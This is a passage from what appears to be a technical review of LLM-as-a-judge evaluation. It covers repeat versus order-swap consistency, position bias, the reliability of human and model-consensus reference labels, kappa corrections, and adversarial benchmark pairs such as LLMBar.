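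Size is a poor guide to consistency on SAGE. Qwen3-4B's verdicts clashed on 12.6% of easy pairs and 38.8% of hard ones, while those of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B clashed on 16.2% and 41.3%. The larger model's design may partly explain this. It is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 3.3 billion, slightly fewer than Qwen3-4B uses. But DeepSeek-V3.1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, and it was also less consistent than Qwen3-4B on both easy and hard pairs (16.0% and 46.0%). Among the older Qwen2.5 models, the 7B model was less consistent than the 3B model on hard pairs, with clashes on 81.5% compared with 68.7%.

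A judge can also be consistent in one respect and inconsistent in another. Feng and colleagues had each judge score the answers one at a time, then checked whether the answer with the higher score also won the direct comparison. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most order-consistent judge, it did so in only 32.5% of hard pairs. GPT-5-Chat had the highest rate, 41.5%, although it ranked eighth for order consistency. Equal scores probably lower all of these figures, since neither answer then has the higher score, but they don't obviously explain why the two rankings differ.

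### When the most repeatable judge is among the worst

Norman and colleagues measured both repeat agreement and order-swap agreement, and found that the two differed. They had 17 of their 21 judges compare the same pairs three to five times in both orders, at temperature 0 and without stored responses. The pairs came from MT-Bench, which is labelled with human preferences, and JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs are labelled for objective correctness. They summarise repeat agreement with a reliability coefficient, which is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance.

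Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat coefficient on MT-Bench, 0.992, but also the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, 0.192. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the answer in a given position wins, so one position won about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B's agreement with the labels was only 0.289 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern, with a repeat coefficient of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

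Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox". It is what the theory predicts, though, since a preference for one position makes a judge more repeatable within each order. Their results on JudgeBench for six of the judges show how little repeat agreement has to do with the rest:

| Judge | Repeat reliability | Verdicts that change after an order swap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
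| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 86.8% |
| GLM-5 | 0.840 | 22.7% | 80.4% |

The published figures for all 17 judges suggest that Qwen 3 8B is not just an odd case. The rank correlation between order-swap agreement and kappa is 0.89 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on MT-Bench, very close to what Feng and colleagues found. For repeat agreement, the correlation with kappa is 0.37 on JudgeBench and 0.02 on MT-Bench. Leaving out Qwen 3 8B raises the JudgeBench figure to about 0.62, so that one judge strongly affects the result there. The MT-Bench figure stays low, at about 0.17.

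The choice of temperature probably contributes a lot to this. At temperature 0, differences between runs come mainly from noise on the providers' servers, and that noise can grow more when a judge writes more before its verdict. Ranking judges by how often they repeat their verdicts at temperature 0 may therefore reflect how providers run the models as much as how well the models judge.

Norman and colleagues switched off or sharply limited built-in reasoning in most judges that have it, including Qwen 3 8B. They say their results may not hold for the same judges with reasoning on.

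Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found an even wider gap with two small open models. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each marked 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same mark all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But the correlation between LLaMA's marks and the average marks of nine human annotators was only 0.275, and Qwen's was 0.340. LLaMA, the more repeatable judge, also marked 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 points for Qwen.

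These judges marked single answers, which limits the comparison with preference judges. Marking both answers too generously by the same amount doesn't change which one a judge prefers, so LLaMA's extra 23 points need not have hurt it as a preference judge. Its weak correlation with human marks would more likely have been a problem. All the answers came from one very weak model, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which may have narrowed the range of quality and lowered both judges' correlations with the human marks. But the human annotators' marks for the same answers had an average correlation of 0.967, so a lack of visible differences is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two judges' marks correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than with the human marks.

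Repeat agreement looks more useful when judges sample their verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open judges three times each with sampling on. On MT-Bench, the repeat coefficients were 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Their agreement with the majority human vote rose in the same order: 55.6%, 66.8% and 71.9%. The order was the same on SummaC, a set of summaries that judges mark as faithful or unfaithful to the source. Three judges can line up by luck, but the result makes sense. A judge that samples its verdicts reveals which pairs it finds close to a toss-up, and temperature 0 hides this. (The least stable judge here was also the one with the most parameters.)

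Haldar and Hockenmaier then made the judges perfectly repeatable by turning sampling off. Accuracy on SummaC, averaged over the faithful and unfaithful summaries, fell from 59.1% to 58.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 69.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen. They conclude that repeatability reduces performance. That seems too strong, because none of these drops is larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. It is safer to conclude that perfect repeatability did not improve accuracy.

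A majority vote over three sampled runs did help, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. When a judge reasons first, temperature 0 may not have the same effect as a vote, because the judge follows a single chain of reasoning, which may not reach the verdict that most chains would.

### Asking the same judge again

How much repeated voting helps depends on whether the judge makes new mistakes each time or repeats the old ones. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of votes from one to five, Qwen3-1.7B's score on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, a gain of about eight pairs.

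If the five votes had been independent, each with a 46.3% chance of being right, the majority would have been right only 43.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues got much better predictions by giving each pair its own probability of a correct vote. They drew these probabilities from a beta distribution with parameters Ps and (1 − P)s, where P is the judge's average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between errors in separate votes, and s = 1/ρ − 1.

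At ρ = 0.95, a typical value for the Qwen3 judges, s is about 0.05, so nearly all of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and voting changes little. Across all single-judge juries on LLMBar, the typical prediction error fell from 7.8 percentage points assuming independence to 0.8 points with the beta model.

The MiniMax judges in the same study were more accurate than the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar but less repeatable. Their errors were less correlated, with ρ between 0.664 and 0.706. If their accuracy was between that of Qwen3-32B (67.8%) and that of the best judge in the study (90.0%), two runs would disagree on roughly 5% to 15% of pairs, compared with less than 3% for any of the Qwen3 judges.

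Swapping the order of the answers reversed the two families' ranking on stability. The MiniMax judges changed between 11.7% and 14.7% of their verdicts after a swap, compared with 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B. Across the eight main judges, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts was −0.957. A developer who compared the families by rerunning the same prompts, instead of swapping the answers, would have picked the worse one.

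Mixing judges from different families helped less than it would have if their errors were independent, which suggests that the families share some mistakes. Debate had a much larger effect. When Qwen3-4B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24.3 percentage points between the opening round and the final verdicts, reaching 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own, so the debate may simply have moved the final verdicts towards those of the stronger judge. Yang and colleagues are also cautious about the result because their software counted unreadable opening replies as votes for answer A, and they did not record how often this happened.

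Debate without a stronger model looks less promising. When Feng and colleagues had several copies of Qwen3-4B debate each other, clashes on the easy version of SAGE rose from 12.9% to 33.4% of pairs.

### The same problem in question answering

The models in Ding's study answered questions themselves, so the results apply only indirectly to preference judges, but they show how often a model can agree with itself and still be wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the entries, where each entry is one student's run of one question. The shared answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement entries. GPT-4.1 was wrong in about 52% of all entries, so roughly seven in ten of its errors occurred with high agreement.

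Answers with more agreement were still more likely to be right in every condition that Ding tested, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The correlation was lowest for GPT-4.1, which also agreed with itself the most. On the same science questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini had a correlation of 0.35. When a model gives nearly every answer with high agreement, agreement does little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

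This agreement partly reflected the position of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and checked whether each model's most common answer still had the same content. The content stayed the same on 56% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. A model can therefore choose option C repeatedly but choose an answer with different content when the options move, much as Qwen 3 8B did with pairs of answers.

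The study has some weaknesses. The samples came from 53 students who wrote their own prompts, and a few of the answer keys may be wrong, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong. Ding addressed the first problem by rerunning 48 questions with a fixed prompt. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini (89% against 82%), and both were right on 48% of questions.

A smaller test on Anthropic's models gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself 94% of the time and was right on 58% of questions, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63%. The test had only 48 questions, so the gap is just two or three answers. That is too few to show that Opus was worse, but Opus's extra consistency brought no visible gain in accuracy.

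Asking a model from another company is a better check than asking the same model again, but it can also fail. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of their shared questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Ding estimates that chance would have produced about five such matches.

In Yagubyan's study, each of the two judges matched its own majority verdict about 86% of the time, but they agreed with each other only 76% of the time. If one answer in each pair really was better, every disagreement means one judge was wrong. Some of these errors would not have shown up however many times each judge was rerun.

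### Why order swaps are more informative than repeats

Order-swap agreement rose with accuracy in every panel where the relationship was tested: 13 judges in Feng and colleagues' study, 17 in Norman and colleagues', eight in Yang and colleagues' and five in Mahbub and Feng's. Repeat agreement was a much less reliable guide to accuracy. It rose with accuracy among Haldar and Hockenmaier's three judges, was almost unrelated to it on MT-Bench in Norman and colleagues' study, and moved in the opposite direction for the Qwen3 and MiniMax families.

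A likely reason is that only an order swap tests the judge's discernment. After a swap, the judge has to find the better answer again from a different prompt, despite any position bias. In the logistic model, it will usually succeed only if its discernment outweighs its default for position. Rerunning an identical prompt doesn't require this, so a judge with a firm default can repeat its verdict as easily as a discerning one.

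However, an order swap tests only whether a judge defaults to choosing by position. SAGE's correlation with errors on adversarial pairs suggests that, among the judges tested so far, those that resist position bias have also tended to resist superficial appeal. Passing an order swap doesn't guarantee that a new judge will do both.

### From a panel of judges to a single judge

Doing well on order swaps isn't enough to certify a judge, even with a correlation of 0.89 between stability and accuracy on JudgeBench. One reason is that these panels include some very weak judges and some very strong ones, which makes them easy to rank. Without the three best and three worst judges, the correlation in Norman and colleagues' figures falls to about 0.65. That figure is more relevant to developers, who usually choose between judges of similar quality. GLM-5 and Llama 3.3 70B changed their verdicts at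 similar rates (22.7% and 25.3%), but GLM-5 was right on 80.4% of pairs and Llama on 66.4%.

A judge's consistency also depends on what it is judging. Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, less than a third of its rate on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were slightly more consistent on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A developer who tested Llama on everyday chat and then used it to check mathematics would have greatly overestimated its consistency.

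Order swaps also miss a large share of errors, even in judges that often change their verdicts when the order changes. Llama was wrong on about 34% of JudgeBench pairs. About 13 percentage points of that error come from pairs on which it changes its verdict, and the other 21 or so must come from pairs it gets wrong in both orders. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives about one point from changed verdicts and three from pairs it gets wrong in both orders. These estimates are rough because the accuracy figures and swap rates come from separate runs, but they suggest that most of both judges' errors were stable.

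Mahbub and Feng found that decisive judges tend to be more accurate, and they suggest that a judge's confident decisions are more likely to be correct. The second claim is often true, but it doesn't follow from a comparison between judges, and their own results contain an important exception. DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate overall than Llama 4 Scout, but it was less accurate than both Llama 4 models in the study on pairs where the judge's own answer was the wrong one. Its decisiveness was little guide to whether it was right on those pairs, and an average over all pairs would have hidden the problem.

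Finally, the correlation may not hold once developers start to rely on it. The judges in these panels became consistent as a by-product of training for other purposes. If developers select or train judges for consistency itself, they will favour anything that produces it, and a firm default is probably easier to learn than better judgment. In experiments by He and colleagues, rewarding a model for confidence mostly strengthened the answer it already preferred, which shows how this could happen.

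If a developer runs SAGE on a new judge and finds clashes on 7% of pairs, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easy version, the judge's accuracy on the suite is at most 96.5%. The judge is probably a good one if it resembles the thirteen that Feng and colleagues tested. But a judge trained on labels that favour long answers could have the same score and be wrong whenever the shorter answer is better.

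## Reference labels and what accuracy against them means

A judge that always picks the longer answer gets a perfect score on SAGE. More complex statistics have the same weakness if they use only the judge's own verdicts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, showed this with KR-20, which psychologists use to measure exam reliability.

Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions and a checklist of ten facts for each question. Zhu had chosen which facts went into each answer, so the correct verdicts were known without human marking. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each fact as present or absent, and gave usable verdicts for 180 of the answers. KR-20 is high when answers that contain one fact on the checklist tend to contain the others too. It was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore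 have scored practically the same, even though 0.5223 looks like the score of a mediocre judge.

The match is partly a coincidence. Haiku got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, and the coefficient would have averaged 0.470 if those errors had fallen at random. They clustered on certain questions and answers, which raised it. Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence of this. With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in the number of facts they contained. A simulated judge that was wrong 20% of the time scored slightly higher than one wrong 10% of the time (0.457 against 0.451), because it graded a more varied set of answers.

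Checking Haiku's verdicts against the correct ones was far more informative. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the facts that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors were in one direction. Zhu's judge marked single answers rather than comparing pairs, but the same reasoning applies to preference judges. Zhu also suggests rewording the judge's instructions to see whether its verdicts change, but that measures another kind of stability.

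### Where the labels come from

The meaning of accuracy depends on how researchers obtained the reference labels. The four main sources differ in what counts as correct and in how likely they are to share the judge's defaults.

| Source | How researchers get the label | What "correct" means | Defaults it may share with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key or executable test | They compare the final answer with a known solution, or run the code | The final result is right | Few, since the check ignores length and polish |
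| Expert adjudication | Specialists judge separately, then review the evidence to settle disagreements | The evidence and the principle best support this verdict | Professional conventions, and popular beliefs that nobody checks |
| Ordinary human preference | People pick the answer they like better | These people chose this answer | Length, polish, position and a confident tone |
| Consensus of strong models | Several models judge the pair and the majority wins | Most of the models agree | Potentially all of them, along with mistaken beliefs |

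Labels from an answer key or a test are the hardest for a default preference to corrupt. A program gives the same output whether it has elaborate comments or none. But these labels reflect only what the key or test can check, so an answer that reaches the right result by poor reasoning can still be marked correct.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 assess 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights using three prompts. Three senior law students then rated its reasoning. With the plainest prompt, the model matched the court's rulings 82% of the time, compared with 77% for the other two, a difference of only one case. Predicting a violation every time would also have scored 77%. The students, however, gave the reasoning from the plainest prompt the lowest marks. Its steps averaged 3.95 out of 5 for thoroughness,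 compared with 4.45 for a prompt that included an expert's step-by-step method. The court's rulings would therefore make poor labels for a preference judge meant to recognise good legal reasoning.

With enough preparation, experts can assess the reasoning as well as the result. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually careful process. Annotators studied worked examples, then did a pilot of 350 tasks in which reviewers checked everything, and had to reach 80% accuracy before continuing. Three annotators then scored each of 1,994 answers and agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801. However, they were given the correct answer and only had to judge how well the response matched it. Deciding which of two answers is more honest is harder, and agreement on it would probably be lower.

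What a judge's accuracy shows also depends on the labelers' expertise. Raina and colleagues tested three model judges, which were internally consistent but agreed only weakly with the law students. A consensus of those models would have produced consistent labels, but they would have measured something other than what the students were rating.

### Errors in human preference labels

Preference labels are the natural choice if the goal is to predict what users will like. If users like long answers, the judge should favour them too. The same labels become a problem when researchers use them to test whether a judge applies a principle such as honesty.

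A cue can predict such labels surprisingly well. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on several sets of human ratings, including one of answers to questions from a Reddit forum. Some of the answers came from Reddit users and the others from ChatGPT. A baseline that knew only which of the two had written an answer, and never saw the text, matched 68.1% of the labels. The actual judges matched between 65.0% and 71.7%, and none differed significantly from the baseline. ChatGPT's answers may really have been better or worse in the ways the labels suggest. But a judge could do as well on this test by recognising ChatGPT's style as by assessing the content. (These judges also rated single answers, on set criteria.)

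People also often disagree with each other. Feng and colleagues recruited 20 graduate-level raters to compare answers to 50 of the SAGE questions, and gave the two orders of each pair to different people. The two verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more consistent, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the model was compared with itself, while the human figures combine order effects with disagreement between people. That disagreement is still what matters for judging label quality, since many datasets rely on whoever happened to rate each pair.

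If every pair has one correct verdict, the error rate is at least half the rate at which verdicts conflict, as with a judge's order swaps. So at least 7% of the human verdicts on easy pairs and at least 17% of those on hard pairs were wrong. A perfect judge could therefore match at most about 83% of the human verdicts on the hard pairs.

Label errors of this kind can make a biased judge score higher than a perfect one. Suppose 17 of 100 labels are wrong, and each of the 17 favours a long answer over a better answer. A perfect judge scores 83%, while a judge that also picks those 17 long answers and is right about everything else scores 100%.

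### Errors that models share

Researchers sometimes use the majority verdict of several strong models as the label, as some studies of self-preference do with a panel of three. This is cheap, but agreement between models, even those from different companies, is weaker evidence that the label is correct if the models make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this on pairs from RewardBench 2 that already had trusted labels. They ran five open-weight models with two prompts each, which gave ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206. With n judges, the equivalent number of independent judges is

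n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which here is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. This number describes how much independent information the ten judges provide about average error. It doesn't predict how accurate their majority vote will be, and Hossain and colleagues warn that 3.5 judges could not replace the ten.

The strongest models made more of the same mistakes. On 400 RewardBench pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average accuracy of 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right on 93.3% of pairs, barely better than a typical one of the three models. On a set of pairs about safety, the same models averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68.0%, counting ties as errors.

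Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did, so using different providers didn't make the errors more independent. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. The correlation between a strong model's errors and a small open-weight model's was only 0.07, and a mixed panel of eleven provided about 3.8 judges' worth of independent information. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate on RewardBench than that of the three strong models (91.5%), because the added independence didn't make up for the weak models' poorer judgment.

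Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern in criterion scoring. Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text, made some errors with high confidence. Language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict in 96.0% of those cases, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. On all seven datasets with graded criteria, the judges also agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Some of their disagreements with the labels may not have been mistakes, since the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

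A consensus label is therefore least reliable where it would be most useful, on questions that most strong models get wrong. If most strong models share the error that the Apollo crews saw the Great Wall, the consensus label on the Moon question will favour the long answer, and a judge with the same error will look accurate. A new judge without this error will choose the better answer, but the label will count that choice as wrong.

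### Pairs with more than one defensible verdict

Some pairs have no single correct verdict, especially when the principle is vague. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking raters about such cases. Raters must pick one option under forced choice, whereas with a response set they mark every option they consider reasonable.

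Forced-choice votes don't show why raters disagree. An even split between answers A and B could mean that half the raters firmly believe A is better and half firmly believe the opposite, that all of them think both verdicts are reasonable and pick at random, or that only A is defensible and half the raters weren't paying attention.

Guerdan and colleagues model this in three steps. They start with the share of raters who would endorse each set of options if they judged carefully. They then apply the chance that a rater misjudges which options are reasonable, and finally the chance of picking each option when a rater endorses several. Forced-choice labels record only the result of the last step. To recover the careful judgments, researchers need to know how often raters make mistakes and how they choose between options they consider equally reasonable.

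The last step can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. Suppose 80 pairs in a set of 100 have one correct verdict, and either verdict is defensible on the other 20. Raters usually choose the longer answer in such cases, so the majority label on all 20 is "longer". One judge is right on 64 of the 80 clear pairs and picks the longer answer on the other 20, so it scores 84%. A second judge is right on 72 of the clear pairs but picks the shorter answer on the other 20, so it scores 72%. The first judge makes twice as many real errors but scores 12 points higher because it shares the raters' preference for longer answers.

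The problem can be large in practice. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by their match with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The 31% is the worst case, and losses on many of the tasks may have been much smaller.

Letting raters declare a tie only partly solves this. A tie means that the two answers are equally good, but a pair can also have a different clear winner under each reading of the principle. If a rater calls that a tie, the label doesn't record the reason for the disagreement.

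### How to adjudicate under a vague principle

Adjudication separates mistakes from differences of interpretation by requiring raters to give reasons. For the principle "choose the more honest answer", it could work as follows.

First, two or three raters judge each pair without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. The order of the answers varies between raters, and each rater marks every verdict that seems defensible. Hiding the judge's verdict is important because people are easily persuaded by a plausible explanation. When human raters on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of those changes would have corrected real mistakes, but labels revised to fit a judge's arguments are no longer an independent test of that judge.

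Next, each rater writes a sentence or two on how they read the principle and which passage decided their choice. On the Moon question, one rater might write that the long answer makes a false claim about the Apollo crews. Another might prefer the long answer because it is more forthcoming. These reasons make it clear that the second rater either missed the false claim or didn't check it, whereas the preferences alone would look like an even split of opinion.

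An adjudicator who hasn't rated the pair then reviews the raters' reasons and checks the facts against outside sources, rather than simply counting votes. Here the adjudicator labels the short answer as better because the detailed one makes a false claim about the astronauts, and made-up testimony is dishonest however detailed the answer. The adjudicator should also check a sample of the pairs on which everyone agreed, since three people who believe the same popular story will agree on the wrong verdict.

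Some disagreements will remain after this review. Suppose the long answer drops the claim about the Apollo crews and adds a useful account of what astronauts can see from low orbit, but gets the date of one mission wrong. A rater can reasonably prefer the short answer by reading "honest" as "accurate", or the long one by reading it as "forthcoming". The raters agree on the facts, and the principle doesn't give either reading priority. This pair belongs in a separate class for pairs with no single defensible verdict, with a note of which verdict each reading supports.

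The developer could instead refine the principle, for example by putting accuracy ahead of completeness, and relabel the affected pairs. The developer then needs to give the judge the new wording too, or its score will depend on a rule it wasn't given.

Accuracy should cover only the pairs with a single defensible verdict, and researchers should report how many pairs they left out. The judge's choices on the excluded pairs are still worth examining, since a judge that picks the longer answer on nearly all of them either has adopted one reading of the principle or favors length by default. Researchers might also exclude pairs just because they are difficult, which would make every judge look better. To prevent this, they can require a written case for each competing verdict and classify all pairs before running any judge.

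Feng and colleagues found that raters needed an average of 10.4 minutes for each hard comparison and 7.3 minutes for each easy one. At the slower rate, three raters judging the same 200 pairs would need a combined 104 hours, not counting the time to write down reasons or resolve disagreements.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

Even with good labels, a raw match rate can be hard to interpret, because a judge that guesses will still match many of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of pairs on which the judge matches the labels and p_e is the share it would match by chance, then

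κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Researchers calculate p_e, the agreement expected by chance, from how often the judge and the labels give each verdict, assuming the two are independent. Suppose the first answer is labelled better in 50 of 100 pairs, the judge picks the first answer in 60, and the judge matches the labels on 80. Then p_e is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

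Kappa depends on the order of the answers in each pair. The usual way of loading RewardBench always puts the better answer first. A judge that is right 90% of the time then picks the first answer 90% of the time, so observed agreement (p_o) and expected chance agreement (p_e) are both 0.9 and kappa is 0. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order.

Kappa doesn't usually correct for a default such as picking the longer answer either. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and a judge always picks it. If researchers record each verdict as "longer" or "shorter", the match rate and chance agreement are both 0.8, so kappa is 0. If they record each verdict as "first" or "second", with the order randomised, chance agreement is 0.5 and the same judge gets a kappa of 0.6. Studies of preference judges normally record positions, so a judge can get a respectable kappa just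 by following a default.

On MT-Bench, the 21 judges tested by Norman and colleagues matched 79% to 85% of the labels, but their kappas were only 0.376 to 0.511. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, and says that an 85% match with one-third chance agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. But the formula gives (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78. Chance agreement would have to be 71% to bring kappa down to 0.48.

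The match rate and kappa probably cover different pairs. The match rate leaves out pairs that the human rater called a tie, and kappa seems to include them. Older results from Zheng and colleagues fit this explanation well. GPT-4 matched human votes 85% of the time with ties left out and 66% with ties counted. With chance agreement at one-third, a 66% match gives a kappa of 0.49. By this estimate, about half the gap between the match rate and kappa comes from ties and half from the correction for chance. The kappas are still useful for comparing judges, but they don't show that most of an 85% match is luck.

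### The same judges on different labels

The gap between judges depends heavily on the choice of labels. The best and worst of the 21 judges were 13.5 points of kappa apart on MT-Bench's human preference labels and 60.4 points apart on JudgeBench's correctness labels.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Rank | Kappa on JudgeBench | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 1 | 0.841 | 2 |
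| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 2 | 0.875 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 3 | 0.545 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 5 | 0.283 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 8 | 0.309 | 18 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 | 17 | 0.715 | 5 |

Disagreement between people probably explains part of the narrow range on MT-Bench. With ties counted, two human raters agreed on 63% of votes on the first turn of a conversation and 67% on the second, or a kappa of roughly 0.45 to 0.5. The best judges already agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, so a better judge has little room to score higher.

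The narrow range also makes the ranks on MT-Bench less meaningful. Neighbouring judges are less than one point of kappa apart on average, so a small change can move a judge several places. Llama's fall from 5th to 20th is easier to interpret in terms of kappa, which was 4.6 points below the best judge's on MT-Bench but 59.2 points below on JudgeBench. A developer who looked only at human preferences would think Llama was almost as good as the best judge, but it was wrong on about a third of the pairs with an objectively correct answer.

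Measured progress between generations of models differs just as much between the two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457, which suggests almost no improvement in nearly two years. On JudgeBench, their kappas were 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. The newer models were much better at finding the correct answer but hardly better at predicting which answer people would choose.

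## Adversarial pairs and the effect of model size

Correctness labels show how often a judge is wrong, but not why. A judge that picks the wrong answer to a mathematics question may have been unable to follow the working, or may have been swayed by the wrong answer's neater layout. Adversarial pairs, which are cue-opposed pairs that researchers build to mislead a judge, help separate these explanations. A judge that can't tell the two answers apart and has no default should be right about half the time. If a judge is right on only 30% of these pairs, something is probably pulling it towards the worse answer.

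### Building a pair

In the Moon example, the researcher starts with the short, correct answer, then writes a second answer with one planted error, the claim about the Apollo crews. The researcher makes this answer more attractive without fixing the error, for instance by adding headings and background history. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes similar tests that add fabricated citations to wrong answers, or format the wrong answers with equations and step headings while leaving the right answers in plain text.

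Finally, the researcher checks that the correct answer is still the better one. This is hard because changes that make an answer more attractive can also improve it. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user writes "I want to argue with you". The better reply offered a civil debate and asked for a topic. A rewrite meant only to improve the worse reply's layout turned it into a useful guide to arguing well, so they discarded the pair.

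Such failures may be common. For each cue in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues began with 500 pairs that people had labelled. When they edited the answers in a pair, they kept it only if Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice still matched the human label, which left between 291 and 397 pairs per cue. Two annotators checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the label was still correct in 97. But this filter also removes any pair in which the cue misled Gemini, so the benchmark may be missing some of its most misleading pairs.

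### LLMBar

The best-known collection of adversarial pairs is LLMBar, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). For each pair, the judge has to pick the answer that follows the instruction. Of the 419 pairs, 319 are adversarial and 100 are "natural" ones that the researchers took from existing datasets and cleaned up.

For the largest adversarial group, the researchers had a weaker model answer the instruction and paired its answer with a more polished answer to a similar but different instruction. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The better answer is just "96". The other answer explains the general formula, 6s², but never applies it to this cube. The weaker model had originally answered 144, and the label would have favoured this wrong answer if the researchers had not corrected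 it by hand.

They also filtered the adversarial pairs for difficulty. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared each pair in both orders, and a pair was kept only if at most half of the eight verdicts were right. Experts still found the remaining pairs clear, agreeing on 57 of a sample of 60.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the natural pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 32.0%, but that comparison is unfair because the filter had removed the pairs that ChatGPT judged well. SteamSHP, a small preference model not used in the filtering, is better evidence. It was right on only 31.1% of the adversarial pairs, yet it chose the same answer on 88.8% of them when the order was swapped. These figures imply that it made the same error in both orders on about 63% of the pairs.

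Zeng and colleagues also tried different prompts, and the most stable one was not the most accurate. GPT-4's order-swap agreement on adversarial pairs was highest (96.8%) when it judged both orders and then reconciled any conflict, with an accuracy of 80.3%. Its accuracy was highest (82.8%) when it first wrote its own criteria and a reference answer, but agreement was only 88.2%.

In October 2026, *VERA* reported that a new method outperformed the strongest competing method at each model size on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Accuracy was 65.0% versus 59.6% for an 8-billion-parameter judge, and 70.2% versus 57.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger judge was slightly less accurate than the smaller one with the competing methods but more accurate with the new method, so whether size helps may depend on how developers train the judge.

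### Qwen3 judges from 1.7B to 32B

Yang and colleagues provide one of the cleaner tests of model size, because their four judges are all from the Qwen3 family. The table compares the smallest and largest judges.

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM (human preferences) | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict (marking single answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% |

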